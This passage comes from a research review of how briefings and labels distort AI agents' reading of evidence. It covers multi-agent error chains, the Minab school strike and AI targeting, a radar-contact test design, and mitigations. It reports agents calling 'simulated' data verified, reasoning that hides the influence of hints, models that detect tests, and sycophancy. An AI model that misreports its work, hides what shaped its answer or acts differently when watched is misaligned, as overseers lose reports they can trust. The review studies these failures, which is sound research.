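Singh and Pawar then put the matching program at each of the three handoffs in the Gemini chain. It caught 75.4 per cent of the errors at the first handoff, 51.7 per cent at the second and 10.7 per cent at the third. They conclude that an error is almost irrecoverable once it is part of a narrative.

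The last percentage makes the errors look harder to catch than they were. The percentages appear to be shares of all 346 planted errors, including those that earlier checks had already removed. Only about a quarter of the false figures were still in the text at the third handoff, so a perfect check could have caught no more than that. Catching 10.7 per cent of the original errors means catching roughly two fifths of those that remained. The matching program also found 65 per cent of the errors in the writer's text in the first experiment, where no earlier check had removed any.

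Without any checks, 60.7 per cent of the errors reached the final report. A single check after the last agent reduced this only to 58.4 per cent, while checks at every handoff reduced it to 16.2 per cent. But the final check could only flag errors, because no agent was left to correct the report. The small reduction therefore shows how little a check achieves when no agent acts on it, and is almost no evidence of whether a late check can find errors.

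The analyst, writer and reviewer could not have misread the filings, so this is error propagation. The experiment doesn't measure the loss of doubt either, because the planted figures were exact numbers with no qualifier such as "possible" to drop. It does show why a plausible falsehood is hard to spot without its source. Qwen3.5-397B, the best of the models at finding errors in the researcher's raw figures, caught 98 per cent of the false percentages but 86 per cent of the false dollar amounts, which more often looked reasonable. A mistaken label of "hostile" also looks reasonable to a ship's crew expecting an attack.

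### Doubts and evidence that agents passed over

Real failures show more clearly how doubt gets lost. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, examined 95 failed runs from two public collections and traced each to the earliest error that led to the failure. Of these runs, 29 came from Magentic-One, in which an orchestrator directs agents that browse the web, read files and write code, and 59 came from CaptainAgent, in which a manager assembles a team of agents with expert roles. Both collections date from 2025, so these agents were old by late 2026.

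In one run, a verifying agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified. In 14 runs, an agent expressed uncertainty, for example by asking for verification, and no agent followed up. In ten CaptainAgent runs, the briefing itself was wrong. The manager gave its team a garbled or substituted version of the task, and the agents never received the real question.

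In ten other runs, the original error was that an agent misread or dropped an observation it had received. The failure appeared a median of 8.5 steps later, compared with five steps when an agent had made up a fact. Wang and colleagues suggest that agents tend to carry a misread observation further before anything visibly goes wrong. But ten runs is a small sample, and run lengths differed between systems. About 23 of the 25 fabrications happened in CaptainAgent, whose runs had a median of nine steps, compared with 33 in Magentic-One. The shorter runs limited how long after a fabrication the failure could appear.

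In 68 of the 95 runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed. Agents acted on this evidence in only seven of those runs. In 41, the evidence was in an agent's input but no agent mentioned it, and in 19 an agent acknowledged it and carried on. Contradicting evidence was most common in Magentic-One, where it appeared in 90 per cent of failed runs. Wang and colleagues describe this evidence as unused, but the 90 per cent includes any runs where an agent used it.

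These runs come closer to biased reading than the financial reports do, because the agents had the evidence. But an agent that never mentions a contradicting line may have overlooked it in a long input. The 19 runs in which the agent acknowledged the contradicting evidence are better candidates for biased reading, though even there the agent may have read the evidence correctly and failed to act on it.

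The sample also makes agents look worse than they are, because it excludes successful runs, and a run may succeed when an agent notices a contradiction and corrects its course. The annotator was Claude, also a language model, and it worked on runs already known to have failed, which makes contradictions easier to find. Wang and colleagues had no human annotations to compare with Claude's records, but they could compare some of its judgements of where an error began with existing human labels, and 59 per cent of those were within one step.

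Agents responded to signs of trouble in 34 runs, usually with a new plan or another attempt, but they never fully removed the false belief or other error that had caused the trouble. The new plan typically changed the next action but kept the belief, so the agent returned to the same loop in a different form. Similarly, an agent told that a contact is hostile might replace one plan of attack with another without reconsidering whether the contact is hostile.

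### How a briefing steers the search

An agent that collects its own evidence may discover that a briefing is wrong, unless the briefing also determines where it looks. *DISTDEBUG-BENCH* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of search on 120 real bugs in distributed systems, which are programs that run across many machines. Agents received an incident report, any accompanying logs and the code from before the repair, and had to name the blocks of code that caused the failure. The strongest models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, found 73 and 72 per cent of the faulty blocks respectively.

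The incident report serves as the briefing, and it can mislead agents, as it did with one bug in ZooKeeper, a program that coordinates groups of servers. The report heavily emphasized the quorum, the majority of servers that must agree on a change. Agents often went straight to the directory of quorum code and searched there. The fault was in a file outside that directory, so their keyword searches could not find it. These agents reached a coherent but wrong diagnosis, though they may have correctly read every line they opened.

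A small choice can have the same effect even after an agent has found the right file. In another ZooKeeper bug, agents opened the same server log early on in both successful and failed runs. In the successful runs, they searched it for the word "Exception" and found the error that mattered. In the failed runs, they read particular lines or searched for entries about electing a lead server, and found only temporary errors.

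Among bugs with no stack trace (a list of the functions that were running when a program failed), GPT-6 Astra found 95 per cent of the faulty blocks of code when the report named the faulty method and 66 per cent when it named no relevant code. These were different bugs, however, and the ones with vague reports may have been harder anyway. Nobody rewrote the report for the same bug to emphasise a different part of the system, which would have shown how much the report's emphasis steers the model.

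Jiang and colleagues also conclude that agents rarely revise a first hypothesis. In 98 of 124 runs, the final diagnosis included at least one of the first two source files the agent had opened. But an agent that starts in the right place has no reason to revise, and 71 of those 98 runs succeeded, compared with nine of the 26 whose diagnosis included neither file. That leaves 27 runs, about one in five of the total, in which the agent kept to an early file and was wrong. Most of the 124 runs used OpenCode, a coding tool that the main experiments paired only with GPT-5.2-Codex and o4-mini, so the result is weak evidence about GPT-6 Astra.

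In medicine, the danger is often that the agent stops looking for information. In *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026), Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues tested 32 models on 20 invented blood cancer cases in three rounds, from the first clinic visit to long-term treatment planning. The models requested one piece of information at a time and gave a diagnosis at the end of each round. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest overall accuracy, at 68 per cent, and Llama 3.3 70B the lowest, at 40 per cent.

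The models requested 57 per cent of the available information in each of the first two rounds and 26 per cent in the last, although the last round included the genetic results that determine treatment. In the first round, 323 diagnoses were wrong or only partly right, and 212 of these had not been fully corrected by the end. Claude Opus 4.5 corrected all six of its flawed first-round diagnoses, while Qwen3 Next 80B corrected one of 14.

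Braitsch and colleagues report that the models mostly had the right broad disease but failed to add the genetic subtype or risk group that the final round required. That is a milder failure than letting a first diagnosis act as a briefing for the later rounds, which is what the result looks like. A model that stopped at "acute myeloid leukaemia" hadn't resisted contrary evidence, and in some cases it hadn't asked for the test that would have completed the answer. The first diagnosis was also the model's own, so the study can't show how a referral note naming the wrong disease would have affected the tests it requested.

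These gaps were hard to detect from the written reasoning. In 17 models that showed their full working, 91 per cent of the reasoning records met a standard for high-quality clinical reasoning, but average accuracy across all 32 models was 56 per cent. If such a model passed its rationale to another agent, that agent would receive a well-argued case with no obvious sign that some tests had not been ordered.

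### The Minab school strike

An outdated label can do the same harm in a chain of mostly people and databases, as the Minab strike shows. The missile hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school on 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran. The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) gives at least 175 deaths, most of them children, while a later UN mission reported 157.

The school stood on land that had once been part of an Iranian military compound. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026), citing a Bloomberg investigation, reports that US intelligence databases still listed the site as an Iranian Revolutionary Guard facility. Satellite images had shown for years that the site had its own walls and entrances, a playground and sports markings.

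The analyst's missed note about these changes dated from 2019, according to the newspaper account that The Decoder relays. Staff reviewed the building several times without updating its entry in the target database, and the people choosing targets received only the old label. The imagery used for the strike was seven years old.

The outdated record is the best-established part of the story because accounts from March to September agree on it, although they rest largely on unnamed officials. There is also strong evidence that the missile was American. Two US officials told The Intercept that a military inquiry had reached that preliminary finding by 11 March. But the Trump administration had still not directly accepted blame when the Associated Press (2026) reconstructed the attack that July.

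AI's role in the strike is disputed. The US military was using Maven, Palantir's targeting system, with Anthropic's Claude built in. In March, former officials and people familiar with the campaign blamed human analysts, Albergotti (2026) reported in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. They thought the site was on a list people had compiled long before the war. Albergotti argued that AI would probably have avoided the mistake, since a simple internet search turned up the school.

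Later accounts give AI a larger role. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, calls AI's part unclear, but describes a preliminary military assessment that the school had ended up on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. By September, officials familiar with the Pentagon's investigation were citing heavy reliance on AI systems and rushed timelines as well as the outdated intelligence. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites Bloomberg as reporting that Maven recommended the site as a target. The headline's claim that a human made the final call is the opinion of David Petraeus, a retired general, not a finding.

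These accounts are partly compatible. People could have left the wrong label in the database, and Maven could then have turned it into a recommendation that looked like an independent judgement. An officer who saw both might have counted them as two reasons to strike, even though the recommendation only repeated the label.

The Pentagon's findings could settle much of this, but it had not published them by 23 October 2026, the date of the EconoTimes report. Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* that members of Congress had demanded their release in July. Cohen found in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that months after the attack, commanders had not ordered the usual third stage of review, which examines the intelligence behind a strike.

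The published accounts don't establish what Maven and its human reviewers had in front of them, which is the most important missing detail for the question of misreading. If they had only the old label and old images, they passed on an error without misreading anything. If a person or a model had a recent image and took the walled playground for part of a military base because of the database label, the label distorted the reading.

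## How to test a classification system for the effect

An experimenter who writes both the briefing and the evidence, and records every answer, knows exactly what the system was given. Nobody can determine this from the published accounts of the Minab strike. The radar contact is a convenient case for a complete test, and the same design would work for code, X-rays or incident reports.

### Three briefings and five grades of evidence

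A simulator generates each contact by choosing an attacker or an airliner with equal probability, then drawing a radar and radio log from fixed probabilities for that type of aircraft. The experimenter therefore knows what each contact is and how strongly its log supports each possibility. Every aircraft is about 25 nautical miles from the ship, flying roughly towards it at moderate altitude and speed. The rest of the log falls into one of five grades, each with an invented likelihood ratio.

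| Grade | What else the log shows | Likelihood ratio for "hostile" |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly civilian | Replies at once with a flight number that is on the timetable | 1/50 |
| Leaning civilian | Replies to the second call, too garbled to make out | 1/2 |
| Ambiguous | The ship has not called it yet | 1 |
| Leaning hostile | Leaves two calls unanswered | 2 |
| Clearly hostile | Switches on a targeting radar and dives towards the ship | 50 |

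The model receives each log three times, in separate conversations, with a different briefing each time. All three briefings state that half of recent contacts were hostile. The hostile briefing adds that an analyst, who works from information other than the log and is right three times in four, has labelled this contact hostile. In the civilian briefing, the same analyst has labelled it an airliner, and in the neutral briefing, the analyst has not assessed it. Before the model sees the log, the correct probability of "hostile" is therefore 75 per cent with the hostile briefing, 25 per cent with the civilian one and 50 per cent with the neutral one, so the model's estimate can rise or fall in each case.

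The phrase "works from other information" rules out double counting. The briefings also leave out orders and the consequences of an error, because either could justify a different verdict from the same reading.

The model does not receive the simulator's frequencies. Given figures for how often attackers and airliners leave two calls unanswered, it could multiply the odds without interpreting the evidence. Its own estimate of how often airliners miss calls may differ from the simulator's, but it should be the same under all three briefings.

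### A description, a probability and a verdict

After each log, the tester asks the model, always in this order, to describe what the log shows, give the probability that the contact is hostile, and state whether it would report the contact as a threat.

The model writes the description before the verdict so that it cannot shape the description to fit a verdict it has already written, as GPT 5.2 may have done with the pointers in the code study. Someone who has not seen the briefing then compares the description with the log and marks every fact or intention that the log does not contain, such as "refusing to answer", or "descending" when the recorded altitudes rise. If factual errors about the same logs appear mainly under the hostile briefing, the briefing has caused misreading that cannot be explained by a different prior or threshold.

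Asking for a description may also change the result. It could make the model more careful, or lead it to use a word such as "refusing" that then affects the probability. Half of the runs should therefore omit the request.

The probability becomes useful when compared with the model's probability before it saw the log. To get that figure, the experimenter gives the model the briefing alone, in a new conversation, and asks how likely the contact is to be hostile. The calculation is then Bayes' rule run backwards:

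implied likelihood ratio = odds after the observation ÷ odds before it

Suppose a model puts the probability of an attacker at 75 per cent after the hostile briefing and at 95 per cent after it also sees the two unanswered calls. Its odds rise from 3:1 to 19:1, so it has treated the silence as about six times as likely from an attacker as from an airliner. If its estimate rises from 50 to 67 per cent under the neutral briefing, it has treated the same silence as only twice as likely from an attacker. The table shows results for three imaginary models given this log.

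| Model | Hostile briefing | Neutral briefing | Civilian briefing | Implied ratios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the label as a prior | 75% → 86% | 50% → 67% | 25% → 40% | 2, 2 and 2 |
| Misreads the silence | 75% → 95% | 50% → 67% | 25% → 14% | 6, 2 and 0.5 |
| Moves its threshold | 50% → 67% | 50% → 67% | 50% → 67% | 2, 2 and 2 |

All three models could give identical verdicts. If the first two report any contact above 60 per cent, they will report this one under the hostile and neutral briefings but not under the civilian one. The third will match them if it reports a 67 per cent contact under the same two briefings but not under the civilian one. A test that recorded only verdicts could not distinguish the sensible model from the other two.

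For a set of logs, the experimenter averages the logarithms of the implied ratios, so that a doubling and a halving cancel out, and compares the averages across briefings. The experimenter can also use the five grades to find each model's threshold. If a model reports contacts above 60 per cent under one briefing but only those above 80 per cent under another, either its threshold has moved or the label is affecting only its verdict.

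### When the probabilities themselves are unreliable

This calculation assumes that the stated numbers behave like probabilities. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) treats a model's answers as updated beliefs only if they are coherent, which it checks by asking about related events. A simple version for the radar test is to ask for the probability of "airliner" in some runs. If a model gives 70 per cent to "hostile" and 60 per cent to "airliner" for the same log, the ratios implied by its answers mean little.

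Asking for the two probabilities in separate conversations stops the first number from anchoring the second. Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, did this with 15 model configurations, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. With open models, an experimenter can avoid stated numbers. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) calculates the odds from the probabilities a model assigns to the words of each possible answer.

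A model with poor arithmetic could still look biased. Suppose it adds ten points to any starting figure when two calls go unanswered. It goes from 50 to 60 per cent under the neutral briefing and from 75 to 85 under the hostile one, so the implied likelihood ratios are 1.5 and 1.9. The label hasn't changed how the model reads the silence. The second ratio is higher because ten points is a larger change in odds near the top of the scale. A further control can detect this by setting the same 75 per cent prior without the label, for example by stating that three quarters of recent contacts were hostile. If the ratio is 1.9 there too, the label is not the cause.

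Asking the model directly for the likelihood ratio, instead of calculating it, may be unreliable. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) reports that when its forecasting system asked for the logarithm of the ratio in a single request, the answers were inflated and often pointed the wrong way. Scoring how typical the evidence was under each outcome, from 0 to 10, worked better. In the radar case, a useful second measure would be to ask how typical two unanswered calls are of an attacker and, separately, of an airliner.

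### A briefing that deserves no weight

*Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) gives a formula for how far to follow a source that states a probability s, is right with probability r and is otherwise uninformative. Before seeing any evidence, the listener should expect:

r × s + (1 − r) ÷ 2

If the source says 90 per cent, a listener who trusts it completely should say 90, one who thinks it is right half the time should say 70, and one who knows it is worthless should say 50 whatever the source says.

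The test should include a label that carries no information about the contact. In one version of the briefing, a training program labelled the contact "hostile" by tossing a coin. Another version gives the label, then withdraws it because it belonged to a different track. In both cases, the label should not change the probability the system gives before reading the log, the implied ratio or the verdict.

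Telling a model that a label is worthless is unusual and might make it more cautious, whatever the label was. The fairest test compares a "hostile" label chosen by coin toss with a "civilian" label chosen the same way, and a withdrawn "hostile" label with a withdrawn "civilian" one. If the "hostile" labels still produce higher probabilities, the word itself is having an effect.

### Finding the noise floor

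Running the neutral version twice shows how often verdicts change by chance. A second check is to make edits that should not affect the verdict. In their study of conflict reports, Muki and Owolabi replaced "said" with "stated", for example, or "Monday" with "Tuesday". These edits changed 12.2 per cent of labels for Cameroon and 4.4 per cent for Nigeria.

In the study, adding "using excessive force" changed 14.9 per cent of labels in Cameroon, which is hard to distinguish from noise, and 19.3 per cent in Nigeria, which is well above the noise. In Cameroon, Llama 3.2 3B changed its label after 27 per cent of the trivial edits but only 18 per cent of the phrases that cast violence as illegitimate. The study's highest rate, 66.7 per cent for "violating human rights", is based on only six attempts, four of which changed the label, and has a margin of error from 22 to 96 per cent.

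Noise can also look like a briefing effect if the experimenter selects cases by their first verdict. Some contacts that the model called civilian in the neutral run were nearly called hostile, and a second run will call a few of them hostile even without a briefing. Liu and Gao had this problem when they sorted functions by a model's original verdict. Changes to the prompt that kept its content the same produced similar flip rates, so they stopped attributing the flips to content. The experimenter should compare all the logs and count changes in both directions.

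### Wording, order and ambiguity

Each briefing needs several wordings, because the code studies found that phrasing can change the size of an effect and sometimes its direction. The introduction to the log, however, must stay exactly the same across briefings. Jhang gave models a new fact about an everyday scene, introduced either as something "you learned" or as something "someone said". In 13 of the 15 configurations, probabilities moved 2 to 9 points less in the right direction when the fact was something "someone said". Some discount for hearsay is reasonable, but if the log were introduced differently under each briefing, that discount could not be distinguished from an effect of the briefing.

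Half of the runs should put the log before the briefing. The order should not affect the final probability. If the distortion disappears when the log comes first, the label was probably changing how the model represented the log. If the distortion stays the same size, it becomes more likely that the label acts at a later step.

Some briefings should also contain a claim that can be checked against the log, such as "hostile and descending". A matching version would describe the same track as "hostile and climbing". Because one altitude claim is true and the other false, comparing them separates the effect of a false claim from the effect of any claim about altitude. The test should again include both alarming and reassuring claims, since the code auditors checked the alarming ones more carefully.

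To measure how much false labels reduce accuracy, the experimenter has to correct for how often the analyst is right in the test. Each log appears with both labels, so the analyst is right only half the time, while the rate given in the briefing is three times in four. Counting each correctly labelled case three times as heavily as each wrongly labelled one restores the stated rate.

Finally, people should confirm that the ambiguous logs are ambiguous. Several raters who know air traffic and have not seen any briefing can each give a probability for every log. Only logs whose ratings centre on about 50 per cent should stay in the middle grade. Muki and Owolabi instead scored ambiguity mostly by how models behaved, including how much they disagreed and how confident they were. That method takes little effort, but it would classify an event as clear if all the models misread it in the same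 way, and a test for bias needs to catch those cases.

### Ceilings and sample size

Suppose a model reports 95 per cent of contacts under the neutral briefing. A hostile briefing can raise that by at most five points, while a civilian one could lower it by 95. The model would look resistant to alarming briefings and susceptible to reassuring ones, regardless of how they affected its reading of the evidence. Kimi K2.6 came close to this in Liu and Gao's study, where it judged 79 per cent of functions vulnerable even when the notes were true. The direction-aware measure reduces the problem but cannot remove it, because a rate near 100 per cent still has little room to rise.

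Probabilities can show smaller shifts than verdicts can, but they are still limited at the ends of the scale. A model that already answers 100 per cent cannot go higher, and its odds are infinite, so it has no implied ratio. Jhang reduced the clustering of estimates near 0 and 100 by asking for five estimates with a weight for each and averaging them. The share of answers within five points of either end fell in all 15 configurations, by between 6.5 and 39 percentage points. In some configurations, however, the averaged estimates responded less to new evidence, by up to 13.7 points. Starting in the middle of the scale is a better remedy, which is why half of the simulated contacts are hostile.

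The number of logs depends on how many verdicts change. McNemar's test, the standard test for paired yes-or-no answers, ignores every case where the two verdicts agree. It asks whether the remaining changes are more lopsided than coin tosses would be. Suppose the hostile briefing turns 15 per cent of verdicts from "not hostile" to "hostile" and 5 per cent the other way. Writing a and b for those two shares, the number of cases needed is:

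n = [1.96 × √(a + b) + 0.84 × √(a + b − (a − b)²)]² ÷ (a − b)²

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false positive to 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect. The test needs about 155 cases, of which roughly 23 would change one way and 8 the other. An exact version of the test needs slightly more. If noise raised the shares of cases that change each way to 25 and 15 per cent, the test would need about 312 cases, even though the net change would still be ten points.

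Liu and Gao's results show why the numbers of correct verdicts lost and gained matter as much as the size of the drop in accuracy. On 83 vulnerable functions, false assurances made DeepSeek-chat lose ten correct verdicts and gain one, a split that chance alone would rarely produce (p = 0.012). DeepSeek-v4-pro's accuracy fell further, by 14 points compared with 11, but on only 29 functions. It lost four correct verdicts and gained none, and chance alone would produce a split that uneven one time in eight.

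The 155 cases have to be different logs, because running one log 155 times would only measure how the model treats that log. For the same reason, Sadhu and colleagues calculated their margins of error by resampling whole conversations rather than single answers, since answers within a conversation depend on each other. With 155 logs in each of the five grades, the three briefings require 2,325 answers. A second neutral run brings the total to 3,100, and coin-toss and withdrawn labels in both directions bring it to 6,200, not counting the short conversations without a log.

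### Why the model's explanation cannot serve as the test

The experiment is necessary even though asking the model whether the briefing influenced it would take much less work. Each conversation includes only one briefing, but a correct answer depends on what the model would have output under another, which is what the experiment measures.

When inserting a word or phrase into the Cameroon reports changed a model's label, Muki and Owolabi checked whether the model's stated reasons also changed and whether they mentioned the insertion. The four general models gave new reasons in 81 to 98 per cent of cases but mentioned the insertion in only 8 to 18 per cent. Mistral 7B, for instance, changed its label 48 times, gave new reasons about 39 times and cited the inserted words four times. A reader would usually have found the reasons for the new label sensible and seen no sign that the insertion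 had caused the change.

The format may have lowered these figures. The prompt asked for the actors, the actions and the reason for the category in one short line each, which left little room to discuss a particular phrase. The models were also very small and did not write out long reasoning before they answered.

Reasoning models acknowledge the influence of hints more often than other models do, but still not reliably. Researchers usually test this by planting a hint towards a wrong answer and checking whether a model that follows the hint mentions it. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) reviews this research and describes models that almost never acknowledged a hint's influence, though they would often have chosen differently without it. According to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), reasoning models are more faithful than others, yet 2025 research found that they acknowledged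 relying on hints less than 20 per cent of the time. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) cites a study of models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, in which the rate was as low as 25 per cent for some kinds of hint.

The result also depends on whether one reads the model's private reasoning or its final answers. In *Lie to Me* (2026), GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged the hint in 93 per cent of its private reasoning and in none of its final answers. A user who saw only the answers would have concluded that it always hid the hint's influence. The scoring method matters too, since two automatic methods gave overall rates of faithful reasoning of 70 and 83 per cent.

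Tests usually plant hints in the user's message, but a briefing may reach an agent through a search result or a database. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested both routes with 15 open models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K2.6. The models learned of a user's preference, such as a political leaning, from either the user's message or a tool. Sometimes a summary stated the preference, and sometimes the model had to infer it from emails or browsing history.

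When an answer matched the preference, all 15 models were less likely to have recorded a decision to tailor it if the preference came from a tool than if it came from the user's message. The gap ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for the larger OLMo model. The models also recorded these decisions less often when they had to infer the preference than when it was stated. Telling the models to attribute all relevant information to its source narrowed the gap between tools and user messages in seven models and widened it in four. In four of the seven, the gap narrowed largely because the models recorded fewer of their decisions about preferences in the user's message.

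Some of the gap may exist because the preference had less influence, rather than because its influence was hidden. Only 43 to 58 per cent of the answers matched the preference, and some of those probably matched by coincidence, in which case there was no influence for the model to mention. Answers matched less often when the preference came from a tool. Even so, reasoning that doesn't mention a briefing is poor evidence that the briefing had no effect.

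A model's explanations are still useful for deciding what to test next. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) checks them with counterfactual experiments, changing the supposed cause to see whether the answer changes. If the explanation is that the aircraft's speed determined the answer, the experimenter can lower the speed and run the case again. The description at the start of the radar test doesn't depend on the model's introspection either, because the experimenter compares it with the log and with descriptions written under other briefings.

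### Models that recognise a test

Models can often distinguish a test from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models transcripts from tests and from real use, and asked questions about where each transcript came from. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation, scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Within each commercial family, the newest model scored highest.

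This shows that models can recognise a test when someone asks, but as *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) points out, asking afterwards doesn't reveal whether the model had recognised the test when it answered. Nor can we conclude that a model hasn't recognised a test because its output doesn't mention one. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) found that the internal states of six open models distinguished test prompts from ordinary ones, while at least 94 per cent of each model's outputs contained no sign of it.

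The evidence on whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour is mixed. *A Model Organism* cites experiments in which altering a model's internal sense of being tested changed its safety-related behaviour, though the size and direction of the change varied between models. It also cites work in which adding or removing explicit remarks about a test had at most small effects on the answers of open reasoning models. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports research that treats recognising a test, acting on that recognition and controlling it as separate abilities. Heidari and colleagues describe a case in which an outside evaluator declined to assess a model's alignment because the model so often said it was being tested.

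In the radar test, a model that suspects a trick would probably examine a hostile label more carefully than it would on a real watch, so the test would understate the effect. Comparing briefings does not remove this error, because the label chosen by coin toss is the part of the design that looks most like an experiment, and the neutral briefing doesn't contain it.

The experimenter can measure how test-like each version seems to the models by running Li and colleagues' questions on each one separately. If models rate the hostile and neutral versions as equally test-like, suspicion is less likely to explain a difference in their results, or the lack of one. The experimenter can also remove the runs in which the model mentions a test and see whether the result changes. Gema and colleagues did this, and it barely altered their main comparison, although Kimi K2.6 had mentioned a test in 14 per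 cent of the cases where the user's message stated the preference outright.

More realistic material should also help disguise the test. Testers can place the contact among a full watch of ordinary traffic and replace some of the simulated tracks with archived ones whose identity investigators later established. A withdrawn label is easier to disguise than a random one because real headquarters sometimes confuse two tracks.

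## Safeguards for high-stakes classification

If such a test finds that a briefing distorts a system's reading, the easiest remedy is to add a sentence to the prompt. The remedy that takes the most work is to rebuild the system so that the model reads the evidence before it sees the briefing. In published trials, the remedies that take more work have mostly done better, although none of the trials described here tested a complete system on evidence as ambiguous as the radar contact's. Developers with thousands of labelled cases can also retrain a model, as the builders of the two conflict-event models did.

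### Instructions in the prompt

An instruction is easy to add, but it can look more effective on the cases used to develop it than on new ones. Liu and Gao found that their code auditors tended to accept false assurances from a static analyser, so they tried rewording the assurances. Each line now presented the check as a claim "to verify" instead of stating that it "holds here". On 83 vulnerable functions with false assurances, DeepSeek-chat's detection rate rose from 64 to 82 per cent. On 66 functions that had not been used to choose the wording, the rate rose only from 38 to 45 per cent, with ten correct verdicts gained and five lost, which could easily be chance.

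The first result was probably inflated, because the rewording was the best of four methods that Liu and Gao tried on the same functions. Asking the model to quote the code before relying on a note gained 11 points, but this could also be due to chance. Deleting every assurance did not improve detection when the notes were false, and lowered it by 10 points when they were true. Printing the cited line of code beside each note had no effect, even though the line contradicted the false note.

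Telling a model to ignore information can backfire. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B to make 65 yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan, with race and gender either stated or left out. Stating them changed GPT-4.1's odds of answering "yes" by a typical factor of 47. The factor rose to about 100 when the prompt told the model to ignore race and gender, and to about 10,000 when the prompt asked what it would have decided without knowing them. A model that is nearly certain can shift its odds this much without changing its answer. The instructions mostly reduced the average differences between groups, but they moved individual answers further from those the model gave when it really lacked the information.

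In a separate test on disputes between two people, GPT-4.1 tended to side with the user, and an instruction not to be sycophantic made it side against the user. An instruction to distrust hostile labels could similarly make a model too ready to classify an aircraft as an airliner.

### Longer reasoning

Letting a model reason before it answers helps some models a lot. In the conversations about default rules, thinking mode almost eliminated Qwen3-32B's bias gap, but GPT-5-mini, which also reasons first, still had a large one. Sadhu and colleagues found that thinking also made Qwen3-32B less likely to keep its original answer over a whole conversation when the correct answer changed. In property chains, the rate fell from 48 per cent to 3 per cent.

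The evidence from anchoring is weaker. The two reasoning models that Huang and colleagues tested, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-R1, still showed a clear effect on 22 and 25 per cent of questions. The figure for GPT-4o was 27 per cent, but GPT-4o differs from those models in much more than reasoning. A fairer comparison keeps the model fixed. Huang and colleagues had two small models set out a standard for rethinking the question before answering it. The share of anchored questions fell from 35 to 25 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B but stayed at about 40 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B. Asking the models to think carefully made both slightly worse.

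Reasoning can help a model notice evidence that its first impression left out, but it can also lead the model to argue for the briefing's framing. The step-by-step arguments that He and colleagues measured tended to move towards the belief they started from. Reasoning also takes time. In Liu and Gao's study, DeepSeek-v4-pro needed about six minutes per function even at a low reasoning setting, which is almost as long as the roughly seven minutes that Flight 655 was in the air.

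### Several estimates, or several versions of the model

People can sometimes improve a guess by making several and averaging them. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, tested whether this works for language models by asking for five estimates in one reply, each with a weight, as in the earlier hearsay study. The models included GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

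Of 45 tests fixed in advance, some of which only measured the biases, 11 found a reliable effect. Only one effect was clearly larger than the minimum Jhang had set as meaningful, and it was harmful. After learning that an event had happened, gpt-oss-120b should have put its probability near 100 per cent, but its answers fell short by about 10 points more when it gave five estimates in one reply than when it gave one. The effect on anchoring differed between models. On a scale where 1 means that an answer moves in full proportion to an irrelevant number, Qwen3-8B's score fell from 0.95 to 0.34, while gpt-oss-120b's rose from 0.04 to 0.20. Five estimates in one reply all follow the same briefing, so there is little reason to expect their errors to cancel.

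Collecting answers under opposite briefings looks more promising. In the radar test, one imaginary model assigned two unanswered calls a likelihood ratio of 6 under the hostile briefing and 0.5 under the civilian one. Averaging the logarithms and converting back gives about 1.7, which is close to the correct 2, but only by luck. A model that accepted the hostile label but carefully checked the civilian one might give 6 and 2, which average to about 3.5 by the same method.

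Kim and Torr (2025), in *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE*, mix versions of the model itself instead of answers to different prompts. Their method, a "mixture of latent concept experts", works in three steps:

1. Run pairs of questions that differ only in slant, such as what evidence supports or challenges a claim. The average difference between the model's internal states gives a "direction" for the slant.
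2. Add or subtract that direction at different strengths while the model answers a new question. This makes seven versions of the model, including the unaltered one.
3. Measure how strongly the new question points along the direction, use this to weight the versions, and blend their probabilities for each next token.

The main test used questions about common misconceptions, each in a neutral form and two slanted ones. With the method, the share of questions that Mistral 7B answered correctly in all three forms rose from 30 to 59 per cent. Llama 3.1 8B's share rose from 4 to 23 per cent, and Phi-3 Mini's only from 21 to 23. Part of the gain came from better answers in general, since Mistral's accuracy on the neutral questions also rose by 10 points. On a set of exam questions, Llama's share fell from 59 to 50 per cent.

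The weighting matters, because blending the versions equally did poorly, and so did a majority vote. Debate between copies of the unaltered model did even worse on the misconceptions, where Phi-3 Mini's score fell from 21 per cent to almost zero. Kim and Torr's method also requires access to a model's internal states, which rules out most commercial models. They tested it on factual questions, where the model has no separate evidence to misread.

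### Checking each claim in a separate call

After their reworded notes failed, Liu and Gao moved the checking out of the audit:

1. A separate call receives the function and the analyser's claims, with no request for a verdict.
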